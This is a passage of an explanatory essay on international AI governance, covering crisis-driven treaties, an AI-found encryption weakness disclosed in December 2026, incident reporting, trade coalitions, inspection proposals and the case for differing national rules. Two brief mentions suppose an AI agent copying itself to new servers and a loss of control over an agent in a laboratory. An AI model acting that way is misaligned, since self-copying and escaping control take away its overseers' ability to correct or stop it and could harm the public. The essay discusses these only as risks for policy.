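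The estimate comes from a model and depends on guesses about how close the rivals are. It also measures only how soon someone, anywhere, builds a dangerous system. Anthropic may still benefit from six weeks of security work, since thieves who stole its next model could do a lot of harm, and the delay shows that a leading company can stop a large project without collapsing. But a company that delayed several times could lose its place at the frontier, and with it any influence over how frontier AI develops.

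If all the leading developers delayed together, each would lose much less to rivals. They cannot easily arrange this themselves, because competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking competition law unless a government approves. Meta does not want a delay, which would also have to include Chinese developers.

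## What could bring binding rules about, and do they need to be global?

Anthropic's training delay and the autumn's calls for control did not bind anyone else. In March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House, a London think tank, had argued that binding international rules on AI may become possible only after a crisis. They call this route "explicitly second-best" and would prefer that governments and companies agree beforehand, but they think Washington has no incentive to constrain its own industry by treaty and Beijing cannot accept outside access to model weights. A financial collapse or a loss of control over an AI system could make refusing to cooperate worse than cooperating. They expect the opportunity to be brief, so they want governments to have rules ready.

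### Three earlier crises

The financial crisis of 2007–08 is their most successful case. It wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset values, and all the major economies faced failing banks and frozen credit at once. Central banks, finance ministries and the G20, a forum of large economies, already existed and had officials with the authority to act. Afterwards the G20 became the main venue for economic cooperation, and governments replaced the loose Financial Stability Forum with a stronger Financial Stability Board. Regulators wrote Basel III, which requires banks to hold more capital against losses. They also began to score the largest banks on how much damage their failure would do. Banks that score above a threshold automatically face closer supervision and higher capital requirements.

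Wilkinson and colleagues infer that governments cooperated because the harm hit all of them, experts understood the cause, and institutions were already in place. Basel III is not a treaty and has no legal force until a country writes it into its own law, yet the United States, China and the EU all follow it without an international regulator. An AI agreement could copy Basel III's automatic threshold, which is stronger than the meeting of governments that the Finnish-Norwegian call proposed.

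In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware, which locked victims' files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but the attack still cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. A lone researcher stopped it by buying a web address. Britain had recently founded its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), whose expertise gave it the standing to coordinate the response, and the government later centralised its handling of cyberattacks. Internationally, the attack helped states agree that hospitals should be off limits to cyberattacks, but it produced little else. Wilkinson and colleagues say this was because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared plan.

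COVID-19 did far more damage than the financial crisis, with an estimated 19 to 36 million excess deaths, but led to weaker cooperation. The World Health Organization (WHO) could not enforce anything, and governments competed for vaccines, blamed one another and disputed where the virus had come from. WHO members later adopted a Pandemic Agreement, but it lacks binding provisions on sharing vaccines and on long-term funding. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is least likely to produce good rules when people dispute its cause, distrust the experts or can blame one country. All three could easily happen with AI, since investigators may struggle to trace an attack by AI agents, and China's foreign ministry has already dismissed warnings from Anthropic's chief executive as fearmongering.

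### Does the crisis argument hold up?

The researchers chose three crises with contrasting responses, which is a sensible basis for comparison. It cannot show that binding rules need a crisis, because they did not examine any rules that came about without one. Their own example of a treaty prepared in advance suggests that a crisis isn't necessary. In 2016 nearly 200 countries agreed in Kigali to cut their use of hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases common in refrigerators and air conditioners. American officials had drafted the text years earlier and waited for governments' positions to align. No disaster forced the agreement, and manufacturers had substitutes to sell.

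Crises also produce bad rules. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the US government used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk until Congress ended the practice in 2015. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that crises do not reliably lead to good governance. They note that poorer countries had little say in the rules written after the 2008 financial crisis, which hurt them too.

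The more serious problem is that the world might not recover from an AI disaster. Credit markets reopened after 2008, and WannaCry's author had left a way to stop it. The crisis argument depends on an event big enough to change minds in Washington and Beijing but small enough that both governments could still negotiate. The Hugging Face break-in was too small, since it led to declarations but no treaty. An engineered virus or an agent that kept copying itself to new servers could be too big, and an agreement reached afterwards would not stop it.

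This is a good reason not to wait for a crisis, but it doesn't count against preparing for one. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaties now, with a fixed core and optional parts that negotiators could match to the type of emergency. They also want formal crisis powers for the AI safety institutes and agreed "red lines" that would trigger responses such as threat reports. The drafts would need regular updating, and the institutes' network would need a link to China, which is not a member.

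### The encryption warning of December 2026

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet by scrambling data so that only the intended recipient can read it. The researchers found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement published by OpenAI, the companies named no algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

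Nobody has reported any harm, so this is a warning and not yet a crisis. It is still a useful test because it has most of the features that Wilkinson and colleagues consider favourable. Every major power relies on encryption, cryptographers are respected experts, and replacement methods already exist.

| When | Who learned of the weaknesses | How |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before December, on dates the companies are keeping secret | The US government | Private reports from OpenAI and Anthropic |
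| By 3 December | Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and Britain's NCSC | Confidential briefings |
| 2 December | The public, including other governments | A warning from the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies, without details |
| 5 December | The public | The companies' joint statement, also without details |

The companies consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. According to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the NSA also asked the two companies to leave AI cryptography research to small teams that coordinate with it. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reported that the companies have apparently kept testing. They argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

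Telling the NSA first makes sense for an American company, but the agency's job includes reading foreign governments' messages as well as protecting American ones, so other countries have reason to be wary. Microsoft said in 2017 that WannaCry's makers had used a hacking tool stolen from the NSA.

Britain learned more than the rest of Europe. The United States had briefed the NCSC, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). The agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, could therefore tell reporters on 3 December that the discovery was new, "valid" and relevant to algorithms in current use, as CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reported. EU governments had to calm the public without reliable information, according to a Politico report summarised in Kurir's *AMERIKANCI DRŽE EVROPSKU UNIJU "U MRAKU"*. Bart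 Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, expected Europe to get the key facts only after a delay.

Public accounts do not mention any private warning to China, through the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September or otherwise. Washington would have had a reason to avoid one, because a description of the flaws could help adversaries read the encrypted data that the NSA says they are already collecting for later (WSOC-TV, *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*).

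The secrecy also confused people. Anthropic had published a different, purely theoretical result on encryption on 30 November. Alliancy's *Washington et Berlin appellent à migrer d'urgence vers un chiffrement* quoted a cryptographer who said an attack based on it would need a computer the size of a galaxy. Some news reports still presented the American warning as a response to that result. The companies said on 5 December that the warning and the result were unrelated.

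#### What the warning changed

Governments and companies mostly sped up existing plans to replace today's vulnerable encryption with post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. The new weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards. OpenAI and Anthropic moved their switch from several years away to the first half of 2027, and Cloudflare brought its deadline forward from 2029 to 2027. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive US government systems to speed up immediately.

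Britain kept its targets of 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest. The EU also kept its timetable, which gives critical infrastructure until the end of 2030. But Clubic's *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* reported that the European Commission used the occasion to press for its proposed Quantum Act, which would let it set binding deadlines. The Commission had published the proposal a week before the American warning.

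The first few days therefore support Wilkinson and colleagues' advice to prepare more than the idea that a shock leads to international rules. Organisations could act without a treaty because standards and timetables already existed. Nothing comparable existed for deciding whom a laboratory must warn when its model finds a flaw that affects everyone. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to press for international guardrails at the G20 summit in Miami, according to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*. The G20 includes both the United States and China and was useful in 2008, but this time the American host opposes global rules.

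### A US-China agreement on reporting incidents

The least ambitious route is a duty to report serious accidents. GCSP's essay on AI's deadliest risks recommends a deadline of about 72 hours, similar to the one in New York's RAISE Act. The essay draws on a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank. The group's president, Sundeep Waslekar, wants international mechanisms to cover only a few extreme risks and avoid centralised regulation. Aviation and nuclear safety also began with narrow, practical steps.

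The closest precedent followed the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986, which the Soviet Union admitted only after a Swedish power plant had detected the radiation. Within five months, governments negotiating through the IAEA, which already existed, had adopted a binding convention on early notification of nuclear accidents.

Radiation also helped to enforce the convention, because a state that hid an accident could expect its neighbours to detect it. An AI accident inside a laboratory may leave no trace abroad, so a government could keep quiet about it. The government might not even know that the accident had happened.

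The essay's suggested list of reportable incidents includes stolen model weights, harmful cyberattacks by AI and serious loss of control. The encryption weaknesses would probably not have counted, since researchers found them in planned tests and nothing escaped. Adding dangerous discoveries to the list would cover such cases, but each government would then have to tell its main rival about weaknesses it might want to exploit. Trust is already low. In September a senior Chinese security official, Chen Yixin, warned that AI in hostile hands could threaten critical information infrastructure (The Korea Times, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*, 2026).

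A reporting agreement would not limit what either country builds, but it would still be worth having, mainly because it could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack.

### A coalition that controls market access

Countries without frontier developers could make safety a condition of doing business there, as Macron suggested in Bridgetown. Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed a detailed version in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). States would set up an organisation to certify countries whose oversight of AI met a common standard. Members would refuse imports of goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting chips to those countries.

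Trade restrictions have worked before. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, barred members from trading the chemicals it controls with non-members, which made staying out expensive. Frontier AI companies also have a lot to lose abroad, since most users of the leading American platforms live outside the United States.

But a country that shut out American and Chinese AI would give up nearly all the best models, whereas buyers of refrigerators had other suppliers. Each member would be tempted to let the AI companies back in and attract the investment that its partners had turned away. Washington could also retaliate with tariffs, as Trump has threatened to do over digital rules. And a company can use a dangerous model internally without selling it.

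Wilkinson and colleagues see a more modest role for middle powers, which can provide neutral venues, cast deciding votes and control parts of the supply chain. They name Canada, Germany, India, the Netherlands, Qatar, Singapore, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Five of these nine signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration in November, and Germany and the Netherlands planned to sign it. Most of the likely members of an independent coalition are therefore moving closer to Washington.

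### A treaty with inspectors

The most demanding proposals would limit the training of AI models. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superhuman AI an extinction risk, drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, ban some research and track AI chips. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist.

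Supporters of inspection usually cite the IAEA, as Norway's prime minister did in September, but the comparison is awkward because the IAEA mainly inspects countries that promised not to build nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep theirs. An AI inspectorate would have to start with the two countries leading in AI.

The START treaty of 1991, which let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile bases, is a closer match. It took nine years to negotiate, and its inspectors counted missiles, which are much easier to count than chips. Negotiators on AI would also need methods for checking data centres, and nobody has yet proved such methods in practice.

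### The case for letting rules differ

Some people doubt that a single set of rules is a good goal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that global AI governance is a long way off and that incompatible national rules are not a failure. It predicts that the important rules will emerge around particular uses of AI, such as credit decisions, drug research and patient care, because that is where AI affects people. A bank regulator in Brazil knows more about Brazilian lending than a UN body would.

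Separate rules can also work together. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion in which officials and experts broadly agreed that having many frameworks is not in itself a problem. Governments could publish guides showing that a company that complies with one framework has largely met another, and could recognise each other's tests. Participants warned that harmonising rules can reduce them to the weakest version everyone will accept. For example, negotiators of the Council of Europe's treaty weakened its duties on companies to keep the United States and others involved. Differences between frameworks still create extra work, and some participants thought this fell hardest on smaller organisations, which have to reconcile overlapping requirements.

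Others fear what a global regulator might do with its power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that restricting who can build advanced AI concentrates power and creates single points of failure. They would put more effort into defences that work no matter who has the technology. The largest states and companies would want to control an agency that could decide who trains a frontier model, and a developer it wrongly refused would have nowhere else to go. Something similar happened on a smaller scale with the American order of 12 June, when one government's decision cut off Anthropic's customers everywhere.

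A global rule can also preserve an early mistake. The UN drug convention of 1961 placed cannabis in its strictest category, alongside heroin, and UN members did not remove it from that category until December 2020, by 27 votes to 25. The EU, by contrast, amended its AI Act less than two years after the law took effect. The EU and South Korea also use different computing thresholds for the riskiest models. Nobody yet knows which is better, but governments can compare the results while the thresholds differ.

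### Where one gap is enough

These are good arguments about most AI rules. If Brazil regulates lending software well, Brazilians are protected even if Argentina doesn't regulate it. Published model weights are different, because anyone in Brazil can download a model that a developer released elsewhere.

An invented example shows how much a gap in coverage matters. Suppose ten developers can each build a model that is dangerously good at hacking, and each has a 10% chance a year of publishing the weights or having them stolen. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one release or theft in a year is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If a strict agreement removes the risk entirely at eight of the ten, the other two still leave a 19% chance each year, or about 65% over five years. A looser agreement that covered all ten and cut each one's risk to 1% a year would leave a yearly chance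 of about 10%, roughly half that of the strict agreement.

Partial coverage still gave people four extra years in this example, which is valuable if they use the time to repair their systems. But they may have less time. In June, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that they expected frontier models to make advanced hacking abilities widely available within the year despite companies' restrictions, according to CyberScoop.

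| Risk | Whose rules have to work | What partial coverage achieves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfair lending software or unsafe medical AI | The country where people use it | Protection in that country |
| Sexualised images from a company's own chatbot | Each country where the company does business | Protection for users there, but not from images made elsewhere |
| Weak encryption | Each organisation that stores or sends data | Protection for those that upgrade, except for data that spies have already copied |
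| One power mistaking the other's AI accident for an attack | The two governments concerned | Nearly full benefit between those two |
| Published models that help with hacking or biological weapons | Every state with a developer that can build one | Delay |
| Loss of control over an AI agent in a laboratory | Every state with a frontier developer | Fewer accidents, but no protection from laboratories outside the rules |

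Encryption is a good example of Narayanan and Kapoor's approach, because each organisation can upgrade its own without anyone's permission. No comparable upgrade exists against an engineered virus. Vaccines and screening of DNA orders would help, but they would take time and leave many people exposed.

Even the last two rows of the table require only the states whose developers could build such models, not all 193 UN members. For now, most of those developers are in the United States and China. The number of such states will probably grow as training gets cheaper and more governments pay for large computing sites, so an agreement will need more signatures the longer it takes.
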